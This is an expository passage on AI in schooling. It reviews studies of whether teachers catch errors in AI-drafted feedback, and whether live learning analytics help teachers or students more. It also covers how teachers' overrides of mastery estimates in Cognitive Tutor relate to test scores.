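In the Eedi trial, every message in a supervised session began as an AI draft. With Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, the tutor gets suggestions only when she clicks a button. She then sees three possible replies, each using a different teaching strategy. She can edit one, ask for others or ignore them all, and the student sees only what she sends.

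In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool for tutors in spring 2024 with 783 tutors from an online tutoring company and 1,013 US students in grades 3 to 6. They randomly gave about half the tutors access. Tutors controlled the messages in both groups, which differed only in whether the tutor could ask AI for help.

The November 2025 version of the paper covers 4,136 sessions. Students passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time if their tutor had access and 62% if not. The 95% interval for this 4-point gain, calculated from the standard error, is about 1 to 7 points. Among students of lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 9 points higher with access (65% versus 56%). The difference between the gains of lower-rated and higher-rated tutors could easily be chance (p is about 0.10), so the evidence that weaker tutors benefit most from good suggestions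 is thin, though the idea makes sense.

Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. Assuming that access alone had no effect, the gain in sessions where they used it was about 14 points. Tutors with access also asked students to explain their reasoning somewhat more often and gave less generic praise. Wang and colleagues found no effect on end-of-year maths scores, but most students had few sessions with tutors who had the tool, so an effect would have been hard to detect. One of the researchers worked part-time for the tutoring company, building the tool into its platform.

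A tutor who asks for a suggestion has usually noticed a problem already and wants help with it. She can probably judge the suggestion better than someone who approves one draft after another, although neither trial tested this.

FeedbackWriter is a compromise between the two designs. It suggests a comment on a student's essay for each marking criterion, but the box for the final comment starts empty, so the marker has to insert the suggestion deliberately. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested it with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. Each assistant marked one assignment with the suggestions and the other without them.

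Students whose assistant had the AI suggestions wrote better second drafts, by 0.50 SD, but did no better on a test of the same economics soon afterwards. The Turkish maths students with the guarded chatbot had a similar result. The assistants had the final say in both of Lu and colleagues' groups, so this trial also has no group that received unchecked AI feedback. Lu and colleagues mention two recent studies in which human and AI tutoring together worked better than AI tutoring alone in middle-school maths. Those studies come closer to comparing checked with unchecked AI, but a human tutor can also encourage and explain, so the benefit may not come from checking.

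### Do teachers notice when the AI is wrong?

Approval rates can't show whether a teacher's check helps, because a high rate has more than one possible explanation. Borchers and colleagues analysed 1,349 AI comments on short written answers, which 117 teachers reviewed on a Brazilian platform called Tutoria. The teachers sent 77.8% of the comments unchanged, much the same as the 74.4% in the Eedi trial, and 57 of the teachers never changed any. The Eedi researchers interpret a high approval rate as a sign of good drafts, but Borchers and colleagues warn that it may reflect time pressure instead of agreement.

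The Tutoria teachers may have been more careful than the figures suggest. They mark each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI writes anything, so they have already made the main judgement. Many of the 57 teachers may also have seen very few drafts. The average was 11.5 per teacher, with a very wide spread, and a teacher who changes 22% of drafts on average will still leave three in a row untouched almost half the time. When teachers did edit drafts, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41.

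Planting errors gives a better test because the researchers know how many there are to find. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had.

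When the proposed grade was too low and was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair one. Labelling it as AI-generated widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, the label made no clear difference. The experiment compared teachers overruling software with teachers overruling a colleague. It tested grades, so teachers might do better or worse with written comments.

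The label seems to matter less than how much of the error remained in every group. The proposed grade was 3 points off, and the list practically gave the teachers the right one. On average, they still removed only about half of the error when the grade was too harsh, and less when it was too generous. Some teachers may have left a generous grade on purpose, but that can hardly explain why harsh grades stayed too low. A proposed grade apparently biases the checker towards it, whoever proposed it. Teachers who write their own grade or comment before looking at the AI's would avoid some of this bias, but they would also save less time.

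Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared people working alone, people with AI advice and the AI by itself. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, and set the AI's advice to be right 80% of the time. When the advice was wrong, tutors who couldn't see it misjudged the praise 52% of the time, while tutors who could see it did so 65% to 75% of the time, depending on how the AI presented its reasons. Written explanations made people follow bad advice more often.

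The tutors also rejected a lot of good advice. They were right on 70% of all items without AI and about 72% with it, and would have done better by accepting everything. In this experiment, human checking made the AI's output less accurate. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and the task involved applying a set of guidelines to strangers' messages. A teacher who knows her students has information that would not help in such a task, including the kind that led Eedi's tutors to change the pacing and tone.

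The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Most approval screens have this problem, since accepting a draft takes one click and fixing it may take a minute. FeedbackWriter's empty boxes reduce the difference a little, because accepting a draft there also takes some effort.

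How much bad feedback there is for a teacher to catch depends on the system. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), 18% of the secondary teachers surveyed called an AI grading tool's feedback incorrect or misleading, and 24% called it vague or unhelpful. These are percentages of teachers, so they can't be compared directly with Eedi's five errors in 3,617 messages. But LearnLM's task was unusually easy because Eedi supplied ready-made diagnoses.

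AI feedback can also serve as a check on the teacher's grading. The teaching assistants in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reported that, for 3.9% of submissions, they would have given a lower grade after seeing the AI's draft. In interviews, they said the drafts often pointed out mistakes they had missed. Those lower grades may have been more accurate, but they are worth rechecking because the Greek teachers were ready to let harsh AI grades stand.

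### How long does it take to check one class?

The answer is different for live chat and for written comments. After the Eedi trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played students. Tutors supervising LearnLM kept up an average of 3.5 chats at once, each lasting 5.1 minutes. Tutors writing their own messages managed 2.3 chats of 3.9 minutes. Dividing the length of a chat by the number of simultaneous chats gives the tutor's time per student:

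- supervising LearnLM: 5.1 / 3.5 ≈ 1.46 minutes
- writing alone: 3.9 / 2.3 ≈ 1.70 minutes

If each student in a class of 28 needs help once, a teacher supervising LearnLM's drafts herself would spend 41 minutes of a 50-minute lesson at a screen, compared with 47 minutes without LearnLM. If everyone got stuck at the same moment, the last few students would wait about 36 minutes for their chat to begin, whereas an unchecked AI would reply in seconds. Eedi avoids this by having remote tutors on call. The researchers estimated that a supervised session costs £0.86, almost all of it for the tutor's time, compared with £1.00 for a tutor working alone.

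For written comments, suppose the same 28 students each answer five short questions for homework, and the AI drafts a comment of about 43 words on each answer, the average length on Tutoria. The teacher's time is

T = n × (c + e × r)

where n is the number of comments, c the seconds needed to check one, e the share she edits and r the seconds per edit. Here n is 140, and e is 0.22, as on Tutoria. Assume that an edit takes 45 seconds, and that reading both the student's answer and the comment properly takes 30. Then T = 140 × (30 + 0.22 × 45) ≈ 5,600 seconds, or 93 minutes. If she only skims each comment for 10 seconds, T falls to 46 minutes.

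Typing 140 such comments herself at 40 words a minute would take the teacher two and a half hours, not counting the time to read the answers. So checking saves time for a teacher who would otherwise have written every comment. Most teachers don't write 140 comments on one homework, though, so for them the 93 minutes are extra work. A teacher with five classes would need nearly eight hours to check the comments on one such homework for every class.

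### Every message, a sample, or a review afterwards

A teacher who can't spare 93 minutes could check only some of the comments, or send them all out and check some later. To compare these options, suppose that seven of the 140 comments (5%) need correcting, and that the teacher spots all of those she reads carefully and 30% of those she skims. The first rate is optimistic. The second is about how often Chen and colleagues' tutors judged correctly when the AI's advice was wrong.

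| Approach | Teacher's time | Bad comments stopped before delivery | Delay for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 140 carefully | 93 minutes | Up to 7 | Until she has finished |
| Skim all 140 | 46 minutes | About 2 | Until she has finished |
| Check a random 28 carefully, send the rest at once | 19 minutes | 1 or 2 | None for most comments |
| Send all 140, then review a random 28 | 19 minutes | None, though she can correct 1 or 2 later | None |

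On these assumptions, skimming everything takes more than twice as long as carefully checking a fifth of it, and stops only slightly more bad comments. It may also give the school false confidence, because a teacher has officially approved all 140.

Sampling protects individual students poorly, since five or six of the seven bad comments still get through. It is much better at revealing a fault that recurs. The chance that a random 28 include at least one of the seven is

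1 − (112/140 × 111/139 × … × 106/134) ≈ 0.80

If all seven comments misread the same question, finding one would probably lead the teacher to the others, and she could correct them together. But a mistake that appears in only one comment has just a one-in-five chance of being in the sample.

Software could choose a better sample of AI feedback for teachers to check than random selection would. Borchers and colleagues trained models to predict from the text alone which feedback drafts teachers would edit. Given one draft that a teacher had edited and one that no teacher had, the best model ranked the edited one higher about 75% of the time, though with a wide margin of error. But teachers tend to edit long comments, so a model trained on their edits could fill the sample with wordy comments while short, wrong ones go straight to students.

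When teachers review AI feedback after delivery, students still get it while they remember what they were thinking, which is its main advantage. Instructors using ClassAid worked this way when they reviewed the logs. This suits practice work, where a bad hint usually wastes a few minutes and the teacher can correct it in the next lesson. It is a poor choice for comments that accompany a grade or might upset someone, because a later apology doesn't undo what the student read. It also can't fix problems with pacing, because the student has already given up by the time the teacher reads the chat.

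A school could reasonably have teachers check every AI draft for the first few weeks with a new tool, then check only a sample for ungraded work if the drafts prove good enough. It would need to know that teachers were catching errors during those weeks. To test this, it could add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, block the software from sending them, and count how many the teachers approve. Teachers should probably keep checking every comment that counts towards grades, which is manageable if there are few of them, as with AICoFe's feedback on presentations.

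Under any of these arrangements, the student is often the only person who reads all the comments on her own work. If students could press a button to report a comment that seems wrong, the teacher could spend her limited time on some of the errors that a random sample misses. The button can't replace the teacher's own sample, because students who don't understand the topic will often fail to recognise a wrong comment. But they can still notice when a comment misreports their answer, as the student who answered "impossible" would have done when told he had said "certain".

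## Who makes better use of learning analytics, teachers or students?

A teacher who checks an AI comment judges one message about one answer. To use learning analytics, she has to find a pattern in many answers and decide what to do about it. A student with a dashboard has the same task, but only for her own work. Most research on the subject measures whether test scores rise after teachers or students get a dashboard, but scores depend on much more than whether the user understood it.

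### From a chart to a better decision

Suppose a dashboard shows the 14-year-old's mastery estimate of 0.12, next to the twelve minutes she has spent on three equations. Before this can help her, someone has to do four things:

1. Notice that these two numbers matter, among everything else on the screen.
2. Interpret them, by working out why she is stuck.
3. Choose an action that fits the cause, such as a worked example or a short break.
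4. Carry it out before she gives up or the lesson ends.

A chart leads to a good result only if all four steps succeed. If someone manages each step 70% of the time (an invented figure), and the steps are independent, that happens in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24% of cases. Perfect noticing would raise this to only 34%, so making a chart much clearer may change very little.

In practice, people also go back and forth between the steps. *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms* (Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, 2023) uses a framework by van Es and Sherin in which a teacher attends to an event, interprets it, and often starts a new exchange with the student to find out more. A teacher can ask "Why did you write 3x = 25?" and change her mind about the chart, whereas a student reading her own dashboard can only question herself.

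### What teachers miss, and what they add

Teachers often fail to notice which students need help, because they can't watch every screen at once. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) reports on four teachers whose seven classes used the equation tutor Lynnette without a teacher dashboard. All four said they tried to spend most of their time with the students they expected to struggle. But the researchers found no significant relationship between the time a teacher spent near a student and the student's test scores before or after the lessons. Seven classes are too few to rule out a weak relationship, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

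More information can make the third step harder. The same researchers had teachers wear an early version of the Lumilo smart glasses and walk around a computer lab while software replayed data from a real lesson at empty desks. The teachers saw more clearly which students were struggling, and also how few of them they could reach. Some found it stressful to choose whom to help. They asked for alerts they could turn down in a difficult class, and for suggestions about what to do or say. In earlier interviews, teachers had given mastery estimates a fairly low priority. They preferred to see how a student was reasoning, partly because a percentage gave them little idea of how to help.

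Teachers seem to be better at interpreting analytics, at least when they know the student. In one lesson, Lumilo alerted a teacher that a student might be abusing the hints. The teacher thought this was out of character and asked the student, who turned out to be colour-blind and couldn't tell the tutoring software's green "correct" from its red "incorrect". The student had the missing information, but the teacher was better placed to act on it, so sending the alert only to the student would have achieved little. This is a single anecdote from a team that had designed the tool, but it shows how a teacher's knowledge of a student can help explain an alert.

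### The Lumilo experiment

The strongest evidence on teachers comes from an experiment with the finished version of Lumilo, which *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes in detail. Through the glasses, the teacher sees symbols above students' heads, such as a question mark over a student who is unlikely to master a skill without more help. If she selects a symbol, she sees which skills the student is struggling with and examples of recent mistakes.

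The experiment involved 343 US middle-school students in 18 classes. Their eight teachers had all taught maths at that level for at least five years and had used AI tutors before. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to three conditions:

- **No glasses.** The teacher walked around and looked over students' shoulders.
- **Basic glasses.** The teacher could also view any student's screen from across the room, but saw no analytics.
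- **Full Lumilo.** The teacher had the remote view, the symbols and the detailed screens.

Students took 15-minute tests before and after two lessons with Lynnette. The researchers analysed the results of the 286 students who attended throughout. Students could ask Lynnette for hints in every condition, and none of them saw the analytics. The experiment therefore compares teachers who had more information with teachers who had less, and it can't show what students would have done with the same data.

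Students learned more with full Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. Teachers with full Lumilo spent much more time with students who had scored low on the first test, and these students gained more than similar students in the other classes. Students with high first scores did about equally well in all three conditions. In the classes without analytics, students who started ahead tended to benefit more from the software. Lumilo weakened that tendency, so the Lumilo classes ended with a smaller gap between strong and weak students.

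However, much of the benefit didn't come from the analytics. The basic glasses alone produced more than half of the gain, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*. Tes (2018) reports that students were also less likely to game the software when their teacher wore the basic version. The researchers suggested that students may have worked harder because they knew the teacher could watch them.

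That explanation is plausible, but the basic glasses also gave teachers information. A teacher who can see a screen from across the room may spot a wrong line that she would otherwise have missed. To separate the two explanations, another group of teachers could wear glasses that show nothing, without telling their students that the glasses are blank.

Kenneth Holstein, who led the project, told The Hechinger Report that he expected the effect of being watched to fade as the novelty wore off. He also advised schools against using the study as a reason to monitor students more, because he didn't want students to feel policed. Two lessons are too few to test either concern. A school that used such glasses for a year might keep only the gain that came from the analytics, which was the smaller part.

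Karumbaiah and colleagues later examined teachers' use of Lumilo more closely, using data on 173 students in ten classes. They counted how often a teacher looked at each student, visited the student, or opened the student's detailed screen. Students whose screens the teacher opened more often gained more, after adjusting for earlier scores and for how the students worked in the tutor. The researchers had expected visits to matter most, but neither visits nor looks added anything significant.

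This fits the idea that teachers help more when they interpret the data than when they only notice a symbol. But the opened screens accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gains, and the teachers chose whose screens to open. Some opened several high achievers' screens in a row to judge how far the class had got. Others gave advice from across the room, so the count of visits missed some of their help.

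### Who gets the extra attention?

When a teacher helps one student, the others have to wait. Teachers using Lumilo spent an average of about 24 seconds on each visit, so visiting 28 students once would take about 11 minutes. Giving weaker students a larger share of visits did no measurable harm to stronger students over two lessons. It might over a year, if stronger students rarely got harder problems or discussed them with the teacher.

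A school can also decide in advance who gets attention, using last year's test results instead of live data. Gurung, Gao and colleagues, in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied this at a US middle school where 635 students practised maths with the software IXL. The students had only the software in the autumn, and human tutors joined by video in the spring. Tutors took the initiative to check on students who had scored below the median for their year group. Students at or above the median had to ask for help, by chat or by raising a virtual hand.

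Unusually, this study compares help that tutors start with help that students start. Its most reliable comparison is between students just below and just above the median, who were much alike apart from the rule for who started their help. Their growth on a standardised test didn't differ clearly (p = 0.58), but the estimate is far too imprecise to establish that the two arrangements work equally well. The groups also differed in how much of a tutor's time they got. In a half-hour session, a student below the median had about 7.5 minutes, compared with one to three minutes for a student above it.

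Gurung and colleagues conclude that tutor-started help did more for students further below the median and so narrowed the gap. The estimate points that way, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Across the whole school, the lower group's test growth improved more from autumn to spring than the upper group's (p = 0.01), but the upper group pulled further ahead in the number of skills mastered in IXL. Weaker and stronger students may also progress differently over a school year for reasons unrelated to tutoring. Tutor-started help is a sensible policy for a school with few tutors, but the study is weak evidence that tutors time help better than students do.

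A new version of Lumilo may show whether teachers most need help noticing what students are doing or deciding what to do next. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a project of nearly $2 million, which the US government is funding until June 2027. Lumilo 2 will support both steps, but in one planned comparison the control teachers will have only the support for noticing. If their students do just as well, teachers mainly need help with noticing. If their students do worse, deciding what to do next is probably a large part of the difficulty.

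### Do students' own dashboards raise achievement?

Dashboards for students have been studied more than dashboards for teachers, but with less success. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2023), in *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?*, reviewed 38 studies of dashboards and students' outcomes, about four-fifths of which concerned dashboards for students alone. Of the 34 effects on achievement they classified, 14 were negligible, 12 small, three medium and five large. They concluded that there was no evidence that dashboards had improved academic achievement as promised.

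Most of the larger effects have other possible explanations. Several studies compared students who used a dashboard with classmates who didn't, but students who open a dashboard are probably more engaged to begin with. One study with a large effect compared a class using technology and a dashboard with a class using pen and paper. Another found a medium effect of 0.72 SD, but its dashboard alerted the teacher, who then helped the students, so it is better evidence for teachers' use of analytics than for students'.

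Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, and the largest trials in the review found little benefit. In a trial with 3,188 learners, those with a dashboard scored only 0.09 SD higher on a measure of passing. In *The effect of providing learning analytics on student behaviour and performance*, half of 556 first-year programming students got a weekly email linking to a dashboard that showed their progress online and their predicted chance of passing. According to Kaliisa and colleagues, these students did better on exercises (0.48 SD), passing rate (0.31 SD) and quizzes (0.25 SD), but their course grades were only 0.11 SD higher, which could be due to chance.

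Both trials measured the effect of having access to a dashboard, and not everyone with access looks at it, so dashboards may help their users more than the averages suggest. For example, if only half of the programming students opened theirs and the rest gained nothing, an average gain of 0.11 SD would mean a gain of 0.22 SD for those who did. But the average matters more to a school deciding whether to buy a dashboard, because it includes the students who will ignore it.

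Dashboards seem to be better at getting students to study more than at getting them to study differently. In a randomised trial with 47 students, those with a dashboard used a reading system on more days (by 0.89 SD) and for more minutes (0.65 SD), but their reading speed didn't improve. A student who sees that she has read less than her classmates can easily respond by reading more, but she will find it much harder to work out from the same chart that she should read differently.

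*Learning analytics*, the Australian Catholic University's guide for teaching staff, cites a more encouraging review, a 2025 meta-analysis by Kokoç and others. The meta-analysis pooled 23 studies and found a small-to-moderate benefit for academic performance, which was larger in higher education than in schools. The two reviews can both be right, since "learning analytics interventions" is a wider category than dashboards and can include support from teachers. The benefit could be larger in higher education because adults are better at acting on data about themselves, but those studies differ from the school studies in many ways besides the students' ages.

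The content of the dashboards may be part of the problem. Tsai and Martinez-Maldonado cite a well-known account by John Hattie and Helen Timperley, in which good feedback clarifies the goal, how far the student is from it, and what to do next. Dashboards mostly show how far the student has got. In one study they cite, students said they also wanted tips and recommendations. The 14-year-old probably already knows that she is stuck, so a red bar showing it adds little.

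### Does it help to explain the chart?

An explained dashboard tells students in words why they got a score and what they could do about it. Chen (2025), in *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, tested one with 39 university students who weren't native English speakers. Each used a chatbot to help write an abstract for a research paper on music education. Everyone had a dashboard that charted their goals, progress, scores and the quality of their questions to the chatbot. An AI model calculated the scores.

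The researcher randomly assigned 17 students to see only the charts. The other 22 could also click on a score to see the model's reasoning and suggestions for improvement, and could ask follow-up questions if they disagreed or didn't understand. Students in both groups read analytics about themselves with no teacher involved, so the experiment compares two levels of support for student interpretation.

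The abstracts were about equally good, averaging 15.7 out of 21 points in the explained group and 14.9 in the other (p = 0.52). On a ten-question test about writing abstracts, the explained group averaged 90% and the other group 82% (p = 0.026). This gap is less than one question, but it is roughly 0.75 SD because most scores were close together.

There are two reasons for caution. Chen reports no test from before the task, so the explained group may have known more at the start, which is quite possible by chance with groups this small. The explanations also taught the criteria for a good abstract, and the test asked about much the same thing, so students might have learned as much from a one-page guide with no data about them. Explanations may still improve writing, even though the abstracts were of similar quality, because an experiment with 39 students had a good chance of detecting only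 a very large difference, of about 0.9 SD.

*Can theory-driven learning analytics dashboard enhance human-AI collaboration in writing learning?* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 52 postgraduates in two classes wrote an abstract with a chatbot, and one class also had a dashboard. This time the students took a test beforehand. The class with the dashboard gained more knowledge about writing and reported more confidence in their ability. They also reported more test anxiety and a heavier mental load, possibly because the dashboard made them more aware of their own performance. Because there was only one class in each condition, any other difference between the classes could have affected the results.

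These experiments are reasonable evidence for adding words to charts, at least for adults. They don't show that explanations would fix the dashboards in Kaliisa and colleagues' review, which were often used for a whole course. A student who reads an explanation carefully in a two-hour experiment may pay much less attention to one in the ninth week of a course.

### Feedback literacy

Feedback literacy is the ability to take part productively in feedback. Tsai and Martinez-Maldonado report that feedback works better when students know what it is for, understand it, want to act on it, and believe that acting will change something. A student can meet three of these conditions and still get nothing from a dashboard. For example, she may understand that she is in the bottom quarter of the class and want to improve, but conclude that she is bad at maths and that working harder won't help.

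Stronger students may gain more from learning analytics because they already know much of what a chart leaves out. Suppose two students see that their weakest skill is "inverse operations". One knows the term, remembers which homework went badly and knows which textbook chapter to look at. The other, who needs the help more, doesn't know what an inverse operation is. A teacher can supply some of what the second student is missing, for example by telling them to subtract 5 from both sides of the equation and try again.

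Some indirect evidence supports this. Stronger students gained more from Lynnette when their teachers had no analytics, and a meta-analysis that Gurung and colleagues cite found automated tutoring less effective for lower-performing students. Both findings are about tutoring software, though, and students could respond differently to dashboards.

*What changes, and for whom?*, however, compared matched groups of students in a large first-year university course, with and without personalised feedback based on learning analytics. Those with the feedback got better final grades, and the benefit didn't differ between subgroups of students. Perhaps the feedback required less interpretation than a chart does. Feedback literacy is also different from being good at the subject, so a strong mathematician may ignore feedback that a weaker one would use well.

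If feedback literacy is the obstacle, schools can teach it. A teacher could spend ten minutes going through an invented student's dashboard with the class, asking what might explain each number and what the student should try next. Students would get practice without having their own results on display. A fair test would compare classes given the dashboard and this lesson with classes given only the dashboard.

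### Has anyone compared them directly?

None of the studies discussed here gave the same analytics to teachers in one group and to students in another, which would be the most useful experiment. About a tenth of the studies in Kaliisa and colleagues' review were about dashboards for both teachers and students, but giving both access to a dashboard doesn't show which of them made better use of it.

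| Study | Who saw the analytics | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and Aleven | Teachers | Teachers with basic glasses or none | More learning, mostly among weaker students |
| *The effect of providing learning analytics* | Students | Students without a dashboard | Better exercises and quizzes, no clear gain in course grade |
| Chen | Students, with explanations | Students with charts alone | Similar abstracts, higher knowledge test |
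| Chen, Lian and colleagues | Students | Students without a dashboard | More knowledge, but more anxiety |

Comparing the best results for teachers with the best for students gives only weak evidence. One randomised trial of a teacher dashboard in Kaliisa and colleagues' review found a gain of 0.21 SD among 300 students, and the programming trial found 0.11 SD for course grades. If each student is treated as an independent case, the difference of 0.10 SD has a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.38, so even the direction is uncertain. The true interval is wider, because students who share a teacher tend to get similar results.

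A narrower interval wouldn't settle the question either, because the studies differ in the students' ages, the subject, the length of the course, the test and the data shown. Lumilo's teachers saw live information about equation solving, while the programming students saw a prediction of whether they would pass. The results might have been reversed if each group had seen the other's data.

Teachers also add their own instruction to what the analytics show. When a teacher reads a chart and then explains inverse operations, any gain comes from the chart and the explanation together, while a student who reads the same chart alone gets no explanation. A school that only wants better results may not care about this difference, but it should account for the teacher's time. A researcher who wants to know who interprets the data better would have to measure interpretation separately, for instance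 by asking teachers and students what caused a set of errors and checking their answers against an interview with the student who made them.

A better experiment would have four groups of classes, all using the same tutor. Only teachers would see the analytics in the first group, only students in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth. The researchers would record who opened the data and what they did next, then test the students without the software at the end of the term.

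Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two groups, a trial needs about 392 students in each, assuming students' scores are independent. If classes have 25 students and 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, each group needs 4.6 times as many (1 + 24 × 0.15), or about 1,800 students in 72 classes. Adjusting for earlier test scores might halve that, but an experiment with four groups would still need roughly 144 classes in total, eight times as many as the Lumilo experiment had.

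Until a study compares the two directly, the evidence favours giving live analytics to teachers when students are of school age and some are falling behind. Lumilo is the only case here in which a randomised experiment found both higher test scores and a smaller gap between stronger and weaker students, and that experiment covered only two lessons with experienced teachers. Adults working alone must often choose between a student dashboard and none. For them, a dashboard with explanations seems worth trying, as long as someone checks whether it makes anxious students more anxious.

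## Who should be able to overrule the system's judgement of a student?

Either a teacher or a student may think the student's mastery estimate on a dashboard is wrong. The estimate determines which problems the student gets next, so overruling it can change what she works on for weeks, while rejecting a hint or rewriting an AI comment affects only one message.

### How an estimate turns into more practice

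The 14-year-old's three wrong first lines left her with an estimate of 0.12. Suppose her tutor gives her equations of the same type until the estimate reaches 0.95, the level that counts as mastery in Lynnette. After a correct answer, Bayesian knowledge tracing updates the estimate like this:

p′ = p·(1 − s) / [p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·g]

The model then allows for learning from the attempt, as it does after a wrong answer. The table uses the same made-up values as before (s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1).

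| After equation | Every answer right | A slip on the third |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95, moves on | 0.40 |
| 4 | | 0.77 |
| 5 | | 0.94 |
| 6 | | 0.99, moves on |

One careless slip doubles the student's practice from three equations to six. Real students typically take about seven opportunities to master a skill, according to *Brief but Impactful* (2026).

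The threshold also depends on a judgement about costs. Suppose that holding back a student who has the skill does 1 unit of harm, and moving on a student who lacks it does C units. Moving her on is then the better choice when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × C

A mastery threshold of 0.95 makes sense if moving a student on too early is 19 times as bad as holding her back needlessly, and a threshold of 0.80 makes sense if it is 4 times as bad. So a teacher who moves the student on at 0.80 may accept the software's estimate but think that missing the start of Friday's unit is worse than the software's makers assumed.

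An override can change either the action the software takes or its estimate of the student's skill. If the teacher changes only the action, the student starts the next unit with 0.80 still on her record, and the software could bring the skill back later. If someone changes the estimate to 0.95, that affects every later decision that uses it. If the software keeps updating the estimate, one wrong answer would lower it to 0.73. But if the software locks the edited estimate, a mistaken edit could go unnoticed for the rest of the year.

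### What happened when teachers moved students on?

The best evidence on teachers' overrides comes from Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, an American course that combines textbooks with tutoring software. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran a large trial in seven states, randomly assigning schools to use the course or keep their usual algebra teaching. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) analysed two years of the software's logs for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that used it.

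The software divides algebra into short sections and normally moves a student on when it estimates that she has mastered all the skills in her current section. If she runs out of problems first, the software promotes her anyway. Her teacher can also move her to another section at any time, whatever the estimate.

Teachers rarely used this power, ending about 1% of sections in the first year and 2% in the second, for a total of 3,124. The software promoted students without mastery 32,038 times, roughly ten times as often. Concerns about students moving on too early therefore apply to the software's own rule as well as to teachers.

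Israni and colleagues then compared students whose teacher had reassigned them at least once with classmates the teacher had never reassigned. This compares teacher control with system control within the same classroom, and students had no say in either. After adjusting for earlier test scores and background, the reassigned students scored 0.15 SD lower on the end-of-year algebra test (95% interval 0.09 to 0.21). A difference that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile, and it is about three-quarters as large as the whole course's benefit in its better year.

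Teachers don't choose at random which students to move. A teacher may reassign a student because he has been ill for a month, and the illness would lower his score whether she moved him or not. Statisticians call this confounding. The researchers tested how much it could matter by supposing they had missed a factor as important as students' earlier test scores. The interval then widened to between 0.01 and 0.29 SD, so a hidden factor that strong could explain nearly all of the apparent harm, though a weaker one would make little difference.

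The harm also did not clearly grow with the number of moves. Students whose teachers moved them once scored 0.15 SD lower, and those moved three times scored 0.08 SD lower, though the second estimate is very imprecise because few students were moved three times. A steady increase in harm with each move would have been stronger evidence that the moves themselves lowered scores.

The results also varied a great deal between classrooms. The estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, larger than the average effect itself. If they follow a bell curve, reassignment helped in about a fifth of classrooms. The reasons for it varied too, and the logs suggest three:

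- A teacher moved on a student who had fallen behind. In about 40% of cases, at least three-quarters of the class had already left the section.
- A teacher moved many students out of a section on the same day, which became much more common in Texas in the second year.
- A teacher took almost everyone out of a particular section, perhaps because she disliked it or wanted time for a topic in the state exam.

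The first of these decisions overrules the software's judgement of one student, while the other two overrule its makers' judgement of what a class should study. An average across all three is therefore a poor guide to whether a teacher should move a particular student. Teachers seldom sent students back to earlier units (2% of moves in the first year and 8% in the second), so the study provides little evidence about overrides that give a student more practice.

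It isn't clear that the decisions were the teachers' own. Differences between schools accounted for 30% of the variation in reassignment in the first year and 43% in the second, and differences between states accounted for about another fifth. Differences between classrooms in the same school accounted for only 6 or 7%. Israni and colleagues conclude that school or state policies largely determined what teachers did. Teachers who can override the system may use that power mainly to keep to a timetable set by others.

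### Why did the course work better when schools followed it less closely?

The second year of the trial seems to support the opposite conclusion. The typical student spent 24 hours on the software, down from 33, and classes departed from the standard order of topics much more often. Teachers' reassignments roughly doubled as a share of sections. Yet the course worked that year. *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2019) reports high-school effects of −0.10 SD in the first year and 0.22 SD in the second, each with a margin of about 0.2.

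Both findings can be true, because a school can change the order of topics for all its students without changing any student's mastery estimate. Most departures from the standard order came from customised versions of the course, which schools requested to fit state standards and test dates. Students on these versions still normally had to master a section, or run out of problems, before the software moved them on.

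The second year also differed in that most of the students were new and their teachers had probably become better at using the software. Israni and colleagues suggest that schools may have directed it towards students who stood to gain more. Any of these changes could have outweighed some harm from early reassignment, which still affected only a small share of sections.

Sales and Pane later studied the automatic promotions, leaving out the sections that teachers had cut short. They compared 2,390 students in schools that used the software with 2,918 in schools that didn't. The second group had no record of promotions, so the researchers estimated statistically which of those students would have been promoted often. The course may have helped often-promoted students more than the others. This counts against the idea that students must master every section to benefit, but it doesn't show that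 promotion helped them, because they also differed from the other students in academic strength and in other ways.

A proper test would randomise when the override takes effect. When a teacher asked to move a student on, the software could allow it at once for a random half of the requests and after five more problems for the rest. Both groups would then be students whose teachers wanted to move them on.

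### Do students choose good problems?

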